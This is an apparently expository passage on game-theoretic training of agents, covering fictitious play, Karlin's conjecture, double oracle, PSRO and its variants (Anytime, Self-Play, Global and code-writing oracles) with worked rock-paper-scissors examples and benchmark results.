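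The comparison with self-play also became less clear when the adversaries trained for longer. Adversaries of self-play agents got worse on average after about 20 million steps, while adversaries of population-trained agents kept improving. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play agent is less stable, which would make such agents look more robust than they are.

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. Only one player knows which is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Czempin and Gleave attacked the player who doesn't know. The attack worked only after they added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless messages, which a good player should ignore. In this game, training against two opponents made the agent significantly more robust than self-play did, and training against 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear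 further benefit.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, rather than how many positions. Simple Push has only a handful of strategies and Laser Tag allows more variation, but two games are too few to establish this. The opponents in their experiments also differed only in their random starting weights, so nothing encouraged them to learn different strategies. A smaller but more varied population might have provided the same protection with less computation.

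## How does adding best responses lead to an unexploitable mixture?

An adversary that beats a finished agent exposes a gap in the set of opponents the agent trained against. One way to close the gap is to add the adversary to the population, choose a new mixture, and look for a strategy that beats it. Fictitious play, double oracle and PSRO all repeat these steps. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to each strategy found so far.

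### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951, two players play a game repeatedly, and each chooses a best response to the mixture of moves the opponent has used so far. For example, if the opponent has played rock once and paper three times, the player responds to ¼ rock and ¾ paper by playing scissors.

Suppose both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so their moves match in every round. The table shows the total each move would have earned against the opponent's past moves. In the next round, each player chooses the move with the highest total. The exploitability of the average strategy is that total divided by the number of rounds played.

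| Round | Move | Totals for rock, paper, scissors | Average strategy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Paper | −3, 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2, 0, 2 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.22 |
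| 16 | Rock | 2, 3, −5 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 25 | Paper | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32, 0.48, 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 36 | Scissors | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 | 0.11 |

Only the average improves. The move in any single round is still a pure strategy with an exploitability of 1.

Exploitability falls at this speed because the players switch moves less and less often. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes how they play one move for 1 round, the next for 3, then 5, 7 and so on, so the first n runs take n² rounds. A move draws against itself, so its total stays the same while the players repeat it. The highest total can therefore rise only when they switch, and then by at most 1. After t rounds they have switched about √t times, so exploitability is at most about √t/t = 1/√t. At the end of every third run it is exactly 2/(3√t), and it reaches 0.01 after 4,400 rounds.

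Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm, because its moves are predictable. But Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players use it in a finite two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Her proof guarantees only a very slow rate, with an error bound that shrinks as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds when the players have m and n strategies. With ten strategies each, halving the bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds.

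### Karlin's conjecture

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at a rate of 1/√t, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The conjecture is false, but settling it took more than sixty years because the convergence rate depends so much on how ties between best responses are broken.

Daskalakis and Pan gave the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, each player picks one of n options, and the first player wins 1 if the choices match. Exploitability can fall as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if the players keep changing how they break ties. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that fictitious play achieves Karlin's rate in the same game when ties are broken in a fixed order. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved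 the rate for a family of generalised rock-paper-scissors games in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), provided both players start from the same strategy. Their result holds for any way of breaking ties and covers the game with unequal stakes.

Wang then disproved the conjecture without relying on ties. The counterexample is a ten-move game in which no ties occur after the first round and exploitability falls only as t^(−1/3). Nine of the moves form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players spend longer and longer in one copy before moving to the next, and the links between the copies cancel much of the progress.

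Even slower games exist. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves and a rate of t^(−1/k), and checked the construction with the proof assistant Lean (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*). With 20 moves the rate is t^(−1/4). With 76 moves it is t^(−1/8), so halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. No single power of t therefore gives a rate that holds for all games. It is still unknown which games obey Karlin's rate, and whether a game with n moves can be as slow as roughly t^(−1/n) when ties are broken by a fixed rule.

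Much of the slowness comes from playing in separate rounds. If the players adjust their strategies continuously, exploitability falls as 1/t, a result by Harris that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites. That paper also describes variants such as anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player also accounts for the move the opponent would make next.

### Double oracle

By round 5 of the rock-paper-scissors run, the players had found all three moves, and an equal mixture of them is unexploitable. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.11 at round 36 because it weights each move by how often the players have chosen it. Double oracle keeps the same kind of population but calculates the best weights.

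McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the method for a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to place sensors. The table of all routes against all sensor placements is too large for linear programming to be practical. But if the sensor placements are fixed, finding the best route is an ordinary planning problem with fast algorithms. An oracle is any procedure that returns a best response in this way, and double oracle uses one for each side:

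1. Start with one or more strategies for each player.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only those strategies, to get a pair of equilibrium mixtures.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's mixture among all strategies in the full game.
4. If neither response earns more than the player's equilibrium payoff, stop. Otherwise add the responses and return to step 2.

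In a symmetric game, both players can share one population. Starting from rock, the method runs as follows:

| Population | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Uniform mixture | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, adding two best responses reduces exploitability to exactly zero. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this game is a worst case, because its only equilibrium uses every strategy.

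The first addition did not reduce exploitability, and an addition can even increase it. In the game with unequal stakes, suppose the population starts with paper. The best response is scissors, which then becomes the restricted equilibrium. But rock beats scissors for 2 points, so exploitability rises from 1 to 2 before falling to 0 when rock joins. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* that exploitability can keep rising until the last iteration.

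Keeping old strategies also stops best responses from circling the disc game in quarter turns. Once the population contains four agents a quarter turn apart, every equilibrium mixture of them averages to the centre of the disc, which has an exploitability of 0.

### Why double oracle ends at an equilibrium

The proof for finite games has two parts. Let σ and τ be the equilibrium mixtures of the restricted game, and let u be the first player's payoff when the players use these mixtures.

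If the method stops, no strategy in the full game earns the first player more than u against τ, and none holds the first player below u against σ. Neither player can gain by switching, so σ and τ form an equilibrium of the full game and are therefore unexploitable.

If the method does not stop, at least one player, say the first, has a response that earns more than u against τ. That response must be new, because σ and τ are an equilibrium of the restricted game, so no strategy already in the first player's population can earn more than u against τ. Every iteration that doesn't stop therefore adds at least one new strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many, so the method must eventually stop. In a symmetric game with n strategies, starting from one strategy, it can make at most n − 1 additions.

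A developer can also stop early and still know how close the mixtures are to being unexploitable. The second player's best response to σ gives the payoff that σ guarantees the first player, and the first player's best response to τ gives the most that the first player can get against τ. The value of the game lies between these two payoffs, and their difference is NashConv.

### PSRO

Double oracle needs an exact best response and exact payoffs, and in large games developers have neither. Lanctot and colleagues designed PSRO to work without them. It repeats three steps, which Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, call complete, solve and expand:

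1. Complete the payoff table by having the agents in the population play one another.
2. Solve for a mixture of those agents with some chosen rule. Lanctot and colleagues call such a mixture a meta-strategy.
3. Expand the population by training a new agent against opponents drawn from that mixture.

Reinforcement learning suits the third step because the opponents have stopped learning. For the new agent, they are part of a fixed environment, so any algorithm for training a single agent will work.

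The payoff table takes many games to fill. If every game ends in a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, an average over 10,000 games between equal players typically has an error of about 0.01. A population of 40 agents has 780 pairs, so estimating all of them this precisely takes 7.8 million games. Adding another agent adds only 40 pairs.

The rule in the second step determines what kind of method PSRO becomes:

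| Opponents for the new agent | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The other player's current learner | Independent reinforcement learning (self-play if both players share a network) |
| Only the latest agent | Iterated best response |
| All earlier agents, equally often | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mixture of the restricted game | Double oracle |

An agent trained against the equilibrium mixture may face only a few of the earlier agents. When the population is rock and paper, the restricted equilibrium plays only paper, so the new agent never meets rock. The exact best response to paper is scissors, but a neural network trained only against paper may play badly in situations that paper never creates. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed projected replicator dynamics. This rule shifts probability towards agents that earn more than the current average, at a speed proportional to the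 difference, but keeps every agent's probability at or above a minimum, so the new agent meets every earlier opponent at least occasionally.

Each training run may also have to relearn basic skills. To save time, Lanctot and colleagues built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of agents at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. It updates the mixtures during play and doesn't need to store the payoff table, but it only approximates PSRO.

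### Why the choice of mixture matters for convergence

PSRO with equilibrium mixtures is double oracle when payoffs and best responses are exact, so the same proof applies. The proof can fail when PSRO uses a different rule to choose the mixture. Muller and colleagues give a symmetric game with five strategies, A, B, C, D and X, in which X beats each of the others by a tiny amount and is the only unexploitable strategy. They run PSRO with α-Rank, which scores each strategy by how much time a random walk spends on it when the walk mostly moves from losing strategies to winning ones.

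The run starts from C and adds D, A and B. The α-Rank mixture of these four assigns probability 1/3 to each of A and B and 1/6 to each of C and D. C wins so much against B that it is the best response to this mixture. C is already in the population, so the run ends without finding X.

An equilibrium mixture would have avoided this. None of A, B, C and D can earn more than zero against it, while X earns a small positive amount, so X would have been the best response. The convergence proof needs an equilibrium mixture because only an equilibrium mixture guarantees that any profitable response is new.

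### What survives when responses are approximate?

The counting argument works for any response that earns more than the equilibrium payoff, even if it isn't the best response, because such a response must be new. In a finite game, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures will therefore eventually reach an equilibrium if training has some chance of finding a profitable response whenever one exists. Bighashdel and colleagues state the guarantee in this form. However, if the networks choose moves with adjustable probabilities, there are infinitely many possible agents, and the counting argument no longer limits the number of additions.

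The stopping test is less reliable because training can miss a profitable response that exists, either by being too short or by getting stuck. In a symmetric game, the new agent's winnings are therefore only a lower bound on the mixture's exploitability. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a mixture against which no profitable response was found with the available resources.

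Errors in the payoff table add to the uncertainty. If every entry is within 0.01 of the truth, a mixture that appears to break even against every member of the population may lose up to 0.01 per game to one of them.

### Policies written as code

A best-response oracle can use a language model to write a program instead of training a neural network. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this within the same outer loop as PSRO. At each iteration, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules of the game, instructions for connecting a program to it, and either the source code of opponents in the current mixture or a written summary of their behaviour. It then writes a program to beat them. An earlier system, LLM-PSRO, sampled several programs and kept the best.

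Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of producing each response. In the zero-shot version, the model writes one program and does not revise it. With linear refinement, the model receives the program's score and, if the program is losing, rewrites it up to ten times. The third version uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and an evolutionary search favours those with high scores. Each run lasted 20 iterations.

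The first test was repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match. After training, the resulting mixtures played 43 programs that people had written for competitions:

| Method | Average winnings per match | Largest average loss to any of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Code, linear refinement with source code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, zero-shot with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
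| Code, zero-shot with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |

The fourth row shows how the model did without seeing its opponents. Its programs still won on average, but one opponent beat them by more than 600 throws. The programs therefore became hard to exploit because the model responded to the current mixture. AlphaEvolve had the smallest loss of the code-writing methods, but its results varied by about 20 throws between runs, so its lead over linear refinement is uncertain. Contextual regret minimisation, an older learning method, had a smaller loss than both.

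A mixture's largest loss to any of 43 programs can be far below its true exploitability. For example, an opponent who knew the code of a deterministic program could win every throw against it.

The second test was 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. Of the three test opponents, one always called, one folded whenever it could, and one played a nearly exact equilibrium strategy for a single hand.

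| Method | Average winnings | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Code, linear refinement | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code, zero-shot | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 39.8 | 0.0 |

Here, better oracles gave better results on both measures. The mixtures from AlphaEvolve won 110 from the opponent that always called, while the equilibrium strategy won 62, because the programs adapt to what happens during a match. All the worst losses came against the equilibrium player, which doesn't look for weaknesses, so an opponent trained to exploit the mixtures would probably win more than 4.4.

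Developers can also read the finished policies. The strongest rock-paper-scissors program ran 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and weighted each by the fifth power of its score, so it quickly came to rely on whichever was working. The best poker program decided whether to bluff by estimating how often the opponent folded. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games like StarCraft, where describing the situation and the opponents' strategies might take more text than the model can process.

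### How many best responses can it take?

In practice, double oracle often needs only tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games with too many strategies to list. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it can also take exponentially many. In one of their games, two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one.

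Suppose the population starts with 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. The restricted equilibrium is then 1, and the best response to that is 2. Double oracle adds one number at a time, and exploitability stays at 2 until the population contains n − 1, when it drops to 0. Fictitious play moves up from 0 just as slowly, because the next number up is also the best response to an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. Both methods are this slow even though the game has no cycles, since the larger number always wins, and its equilibrium is a single pure strategy.

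Such a game can have a huge number of strategies but a short description. The players give their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With k digits there are 2ᵏ numbers, but the game needs only a few states per digit to track who is ahead and whether the difference could still be exactly one. For k = 20, double oracle starting from 0 adds about a million strategies. Zhang and Sandholm proved that the expected number of iterations also grows in proportion to 2ᵏ when the starting numbers are random, even if the developer will accept a moderately exploitable result.

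Zhang and Sandholm proved a weaker result for tree-shaped games, such as poker, in which each position has only one possible history. The method can still take exponentially many iterations in these games, but to prove this they assumed that the start is badly chosen and that every tie between equilibria or best responses is broken in the worst possible way. They left open whether these assumptions are necessary. Two variants, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, need only polynomially many iterations in these games.

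Changing the rule for choosing the mixture doesn't remove the problem if the new rule depends only on the payoffs between current members of the population. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved this for every such rule, including equilibrium mixtures, uniform mixtures, α-Rank and projected replicator dynamics. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding all N. The theorem assumes exact best responses, so training them more accurately would not help.

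The proof constructs the game while following the rule. The rule can't use payoffs for strategies outside the population, so those payoffs can be chosen after it has picked a mixture. Each new strategy has to meet three conditions:

- It is the best response to the current mixture.
- It was not a best response to any earlier mixture, so the history of the run stays the same.
- It beats every strategy already in the population.

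If the construction reaches N strategies, the last one beats all the others, so it is the only unexploitable strategy, and PSRO adds it last. If an existing strategy already does well enough against the current mixture, the construction adds no new one. PSRO then adds another copy of a strategy it already has, and if this keeps happening, PSRO never reaches the equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that these games aren't inherently slow to solve. For any odd number S up to N, they can build a game with the same worst case for the chosen rule but with an equilibrium that uses S strategies. A different rule reaches an equilibrium of that game in at most S + 2 iterations. If N is 100 and S is 1, this rule needs at most 3 iterations, while the chosen rule needs at least 99. The faster rule chooses its mixtures using payoffs from the full game, including payoffs for strategies that PSRO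 has not yet found.

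## Can a population be grown to minimise exploitability itself?

PSRO with equilibrium mixtures chooses a mixture that no member of the population can beat, but strategies outside the population may still beat it badly. For example, if the population contains only rock and paper, the restricted equilibrium always plays paper, which loses to scissors and so has an exploitability of 1. A mixture of 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper has an exploitability of 1/3, because paper earns 1/3 against it, scissors earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and rock loses 2/3.

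Rock is worth keeping only because it beats scissors, which the restricted game doesn't contain.

*Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with higher stakes. The second of three strategies beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. If both players are restricted to the first two strategies, they both play the second at equilibrium, and their exploitabilities add up to 4. If both instead played the first strategy 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time, the total would fall to 4/3. In a ten-strategy version of this game, the exploitability of double oracle rose at every iteration except the last.

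### Population exploitability

A population's exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can reach:

PE(P) = min over σ of max over w of φ(w, σ)

Here σ is a mixture of members of P, and w can be any opponent in the full game. If P contains only rock and paper, the value is 1/3. Against a mixture that plays rock with probability r, paper earns r and scissors earns 1 − 2r. Twice paper's payoff plus scissors' payoff is always 1, so the two payoffs can't both be below 1/3.

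The minimax theorem allows us to swap the minimum and the maximum, provided that the opponent may also use mixtures:

PE(P) = max over τ of min over v in P of φ(τ, v)

The right-hand side is the best score that any strategy τ can reach against P, which is what a developer maximises when training an agent against a fixed set of opponents. For rock and paper the best score was 1/3, which is also their population exploitability. A developer can therefore conclude from a high score that the fixed set is weak, but not that the agent is strong.

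*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines population exploitability as the most that any set of strategies could win from the population. Zhang and colleagues define it as a minimum over mixtures. The minimax theorem makes the two definitions equal. If the players have separate populations, both papers average the two players' figures.

Population exploitability can't rise when a population grows, because the old mixtures are still available. It is zero exactly when some mixture of the members is unexploitable. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock beats scissors for 2 points, it falls steadily while the restricted equilibrium gets worse and then better:

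| Population | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Paper | 1 | Paper | 1 |
| Paper, scissors | Scissors | 2 | Half paper, half scissors | ½ |
| Rock, paper, scissors | (¼, ½, ¼) | 0 | (¼, ½, ¼) | 0 |

The second population is better than the first, although a developer who looked only at the restricted equilibrium would conclude the opposite.

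Population exploitability measures how well a population can play, not how useful its members are for training or testing others. For example, a population whose only member plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has a population exploitability of zero but gives a learner no training signal.

### Anytime PSRO

The obvious fix is to play the population's least exploitable mixture instead of the restricted equilibrium. Anytime double oracle, McAleer and colleagues' exact version of this idea, solves a game for each player in which that player may mix only members of the population, while the opponent may use any strategy. It then adds a best response to the resulting mixture and repeats.

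Ties between best responses matter more here than in ordinary double oracle. Against 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, both paper and scissors earn 1/3. Adding paper again would achieve nothing, so the method has to choose a best response that isn't yet in the population.

In a symmetric game, the population's least exploitable mixture σ has a best response outside the population whenever the population exploitability e is above zero. By the minimax identity, some opponent mixture τ earns at least e against every member of the population, and therefore against σ. No strategy earns more than e against σ, so τ must consist entirely of best responses to σ. If all of these were already in the population, τ would earn at least e against itself. But every strategy, mixed or not, earns zero against itself, so at least one of the best responses must be new. In a game with n strategies, anytime double oracle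 therefore reaches an unexploitable mixture after at most n − 1 additions.

For large games, McAleer and colleagues replaced the exact solution with two learners that train together. Each iteration of Anytime PSRO starts with equal weights on all members and then alternates between two steps:

1. A reinforcement learning agent plays against the current mixture for a short time and moves towards a best response.
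2. A no-regret algorithm changes the weights in response to that agent, shifting probability to the members that do well against it.

At the end of the iteration, the trained agent joins the population. The no-regret algorithm may be multiplicative weights or Exp3, a variant that uses only the payoff of the strategy it has just drawn. Neither requires a table of payoffs between all members of the population.

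The guarantee comes from the same argument as the no-regret proof of the minimax theorem. If the opponent plays an exact best response after every change of weights, the average mixture comes within ε of the least exploitable one, where ε is the learner's average regret. Write σₜ for the mixture after iteration t and Pₜ for the population. Then

exploitability of σₜ₊₁ ≤ PE(Pₜ₊₁) + ε ≤ PE(Pₜ) + ε ≤ exploitability of σₜ + ε

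The middle step holds because the population has only grown. With two separate populations, each player can contribute an error of ε, so the total can rise by at most 2ε. McAleer and colleagues therefore call the method "anytime", since a developer can stop after any iteration without ending up much worse off than before, which matters in games too large for PSRO to finish.

In practice the opponent is only an approximate best response, which weakens the guarantee. On small versions of Battleship and the bidding game Goofspiel, Anytime PSRO's exploitability varied considerably between iterations. McAleer and colleagues suspect that the no-regret learner didn't have enough time to converge. On other games, including Leduc poker, exploitability rarely rose by much.

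A simpler safeguard is to run ordinary PSRO and keep the least exploitable mixture seen so far. That mixture's exploitability can't increase either, but this method did slightly worse than Anytime PSRO in McAleer and colleagues' comparison. It also requires the developer to measure exploitability after every iteration, whereas Anytime PSRO trains an approximate best response anyway.

### Adding a stochastic policy

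Choosing the weights well doesn't guarantee that the next member will be useful. The best addition is an unexploitable strategy, which reduces population exploitability to zero at once. But in many games every such strategy is a mixture, and a best-response learner usually produces a deterministic policy.

A cycle of five strategies shows the difference. Each strategy beats the one before it by 1, strategy 1 beats strategy 5 by 1, and all other pairs tie. Against a mixture with probabilities p₁ to p₅, strategy 3 earns p₂ − p₄, and the other payoffs follow the same pattern. The five payoffs add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the mixture is exploitable. They are all zero only when p₁ = p₃ = p₅ = p₂ = p₄. The uniform mixture is therefore the only equilibrium, and a method that adds pure strategies needs all five to reach it.

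| Population | Exploitability of restricted equilibrium | Least exploitable mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | ½, ½ | ½ |
| 1, 2, 3 | ½ to 1 | ½, ¼, ¼ | ¼ |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | ½ to 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.2 each | 0 |

The ranges appear because some restricted games have several equilibria. With four strategies, the best mixture has an exploitability of 0.1, while the best restricted equilibrium has 0.5. A single stochastic policy that plays all five strategies equally could replace the whole population.

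*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a six-strategy cycle to make this point and states that methods restricted to pure best responses must add all six. This is wrong, because a cycle of even length has more than one equilibrium. With six strategies, the equilibrium conditions require p₁ = p₃ = p₅ and p₂ = p₄ = p₆, but the two groups can have different probabilities. Playing strategies 1, 3 and 5 a third of the time each is therefore unexploitable. The difference between odd and even cycles follows from Balduzzi and colleagues' result that the payoff matrix of an n-strategy cycle has rank n − 1 if n is odd and n − 2 if n is even.

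The 2024 version of the paper repeats the claim and tests the methods on a cycle of 50 strategies, where 25 alternating strategies are enough. The mistake has little practical effect because anytime double oracle, starting from one strategy, adds the others in order around the cycle and collects 49 of the 50 before it has a complete alternating set.

Self-Play PSRO adds a stochastic policy as well as a best response. During each iteration, three things train together:

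- The opponent learns to beat the current mixture, as in Anytime PSRO.
- A new policy learns to beat that opponent.
- A no-regret algorithm adjusts the mixture, which includes the new policy while it is still learning.

The new policy keeps changing because the opponent keeps adapting. At the end of the iteration, the developer adds the average of all the new policy's versions to the population, along with the best response. To play this average, the developer can either draw from saved copies of the policy or train a separate network to imitate the policy's recorded moves.

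McAleer and colleagues train the new policy partly on games played by other members of the population, so the method needs no more games than Anytime PSRO, but it needs more computation because there is another network to train. The average policy represents many deterministic policies, so comparing the methods by the number of games played is fairer to PSRO than comparing them by the number of members they add.

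Self-Play PSRO reduced exploitability much faster than PSRO or Anytime PSRO in most of the tests. These included the 50-strategy cycle, a payoff table from AlphaStar's league, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, small versions of Battleship and four rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The advantage was largest in the first few iterations.

McAleer and colleagues also looked at which population members the final mixtures used. The no-regret learner gave the most weight to the new policy trained in the same iteration. It gave averaged policies from earlier iterations at least as much weight as the best responses, so the averaged policies were contributing to the result.

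Two variants help explain why. When McAleer and colleagues added only the last version of the new policy instead of its average, the method still beat Anytime PSRO, but by less. When they replaced the no-regret mixture with the restricted equilibrium, exploitability rose sharply during some runs. In matrix games, this happens because the opponent then trains against a fixed mixture and settles on one response. The new policy settles on a reply to that response, so its average is little more than another pure strategy.

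Later in training, Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, because the no-regret algorithm has more strategies to weigh and one of them is still changing. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to Anytime PSRO after some iterations but have no rule for when to switch. The averaged policy is also not guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium. In some matrix games, ordinary PSRO finished with lower exploitability than both methods because it solves its restricted game exactly.

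### Choosing an addition by its effect on the population

Anytime PSRO measures the current population and then adds a response to one mixture, without checking how much the response will reduce population exploitability. Zhang and colleagues designed Global PSRO to make this check. It trains several candidate responses, estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate.

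The candidates are responses to different mixtures of the current population. Most experiments used 16 mixtures, one from the restricted equilibrium and 15 drawn uniformly at random from all possible weights. Random mixtures can produce useful variety because the best response is usually the same over a whole region of mixtures. If the population contains only rock and paper, the best response is scissors when the probability of rock is below 1/3 and paper when it is above 1/3. A single random mixture therefore leads to scissors a third of the time, and at least one of 15 does so 99.8% of the time.

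Large populations are harder to cover in this way. A random mixture of 40 members almost never puts more than half its weight on one member, so a response that works only against nearly pure mixtures is unlikely to appear.

Training 16 separate networks would take a lot of compute, so one network produces all the candidates. It receives the mixture's weights as an additional input and learns to respond to each mixture. A second network of the same kind plays the opponent in the evaluation. For each enlarged population, a no-regret learner adjusts the weights while this opponent is trained to exploit the resulting mixture, as in Anytime PSRO. The opponent's final winnings are the estimate of population exploitability.

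Choosing the lowest of 16 estimates favours populations whose opponent was undertrained. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a correction to each estimate:

(1 − q) × (E − u)

Here q is the weight that the no-regret learner gave to the candidate, E is the earlier estimate for the population without the candidate, and u is what the new opponent wins from the mixture that produced E. If the learner gives no weight to the candidate and returns to that old mixture, q is 0 and the uncorrected estimate is u, so the corrected score is u + (E − u) = E. An apparent improvement that came from a weaker opponent therefore doesn't improve the candidate's score. If the candidate receives all the weight, the correction is zero.

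Each round of Global PSRO adds both the winning candidate and the opponent trained against the population that includes that candidate. If best responses are exact, Global PSRO keeps the convergence guarantee of PSRO with equilibrium mixtures, as long as the response to the restricted equilibrium is always among the candidates and wins any ties.

Zhang and colleagues had constructed games in which a given rule for choosing mixtures fails or has to add every strategy. They proved that their selection method can avoid this. In one such family, the game has a single unexploitable strategy, and the expected number of additions is at most

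2 + 2 / (1 − (1 − c)ᴷ⁻¹)

where K is the number of candidates and c is the smallest chance that a random mixture leads to the missing strategy. As K grows, the bound approaches 4. With 16 candidates and c = 0.01, it is about 16, compared with at least 99 for the unlucky rule in a game with 100 strategies. But c depends on the game, and a developer will rarely know it.

Choosing among candidates does not help if the best response to every mixture is a poor addition. In the number game that Zhang and Sandholm used, the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. Suppose the population contains the numbers from 0 to k. If h is the largest number with positive weight in a mixture, h + 1 scores more than 1 against it, while any number above h + 1 scores exactly 1. The best response is therefore never larger than k + 1. Anytime double oracle still raises the population's largest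 number by one at a time, and Global PSRO raises it by at most two per round.

Population exploitability can't fall below 1 in this game until the largest number is added, because the number just above the population's highest beats every member. Self-Play PSRO might get there in fewer iterations. Its new policy responds to an opponent that is responding to a mixture containing the new policy, so both could move up several numbers within one iteration.

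### Results on Goofspiel

The largest test of Global PSRO was Goofspiel with 13 cards, in which two players repeatedly choose cards at the same time to bid for prizes. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps of play, including those that Global PSRO spent on evaluating candidates. They repeated each experiment four times. The table shows estimated population exploitability for some of the methods, including NeuPL, which stores its whole population in one network:

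| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSRO with α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with uniform mixture | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |

Global PSRO finished with about a quarter of the exploitability of PSRO or Anytime PSRO. After 38.4 million steps its exploitability was 0.160, lower than either of the others reached with four times as many steps. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than ordinary PSRO early on, but not by the end. Choosing safer weights helped most while the populations were small.

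Like Global PSRO, NeuPL shares one network among many policies. It was ahead of Global PSRO at 19.2 million steps but fell behind afterwards, so parameter sharing alone does not explain Global PSRO's final result.

The figures are estimates because an exact calculation would take too much computation. Global PSRO's average rises from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although true population exploitability can't rise when a population grows. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.046 and 0.19 is much larger. The evaluation uses a no-regret learner and a trained opponent, as Global PSRO does when choosing its candidates, but with a larger budget. Both could therefore miss a weakness that this kind of opponent tends not to find.

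Population exploitability could be calculated exactly in smaller games. Global PSRO had the lowest in Leduc poker and a small version of Liar's Dice. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, PSRO with the restricted equilibrium did slightly better. The restricted game there soon resembles the full game, so considering strategies outside it helps less.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Results worsened most when the method used only the response to the restricted equilibrium and when it chose a candidate at random. Random choice leaves the candidates unchanged, so it isolates the value of selection. Drawing mixtures only from the neighbourhood of the restricted equilibrium also worsened the results. Replacing the estimates with exact values gave a modest further improvement, which suggests that the estimates were good enough to rank candidates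 in these games.

### Does diversity help?

Other developers try to improve a population by making its members different from one another. This takes less computation than testing every candidate, but it works only if the differences reduce exploitability.

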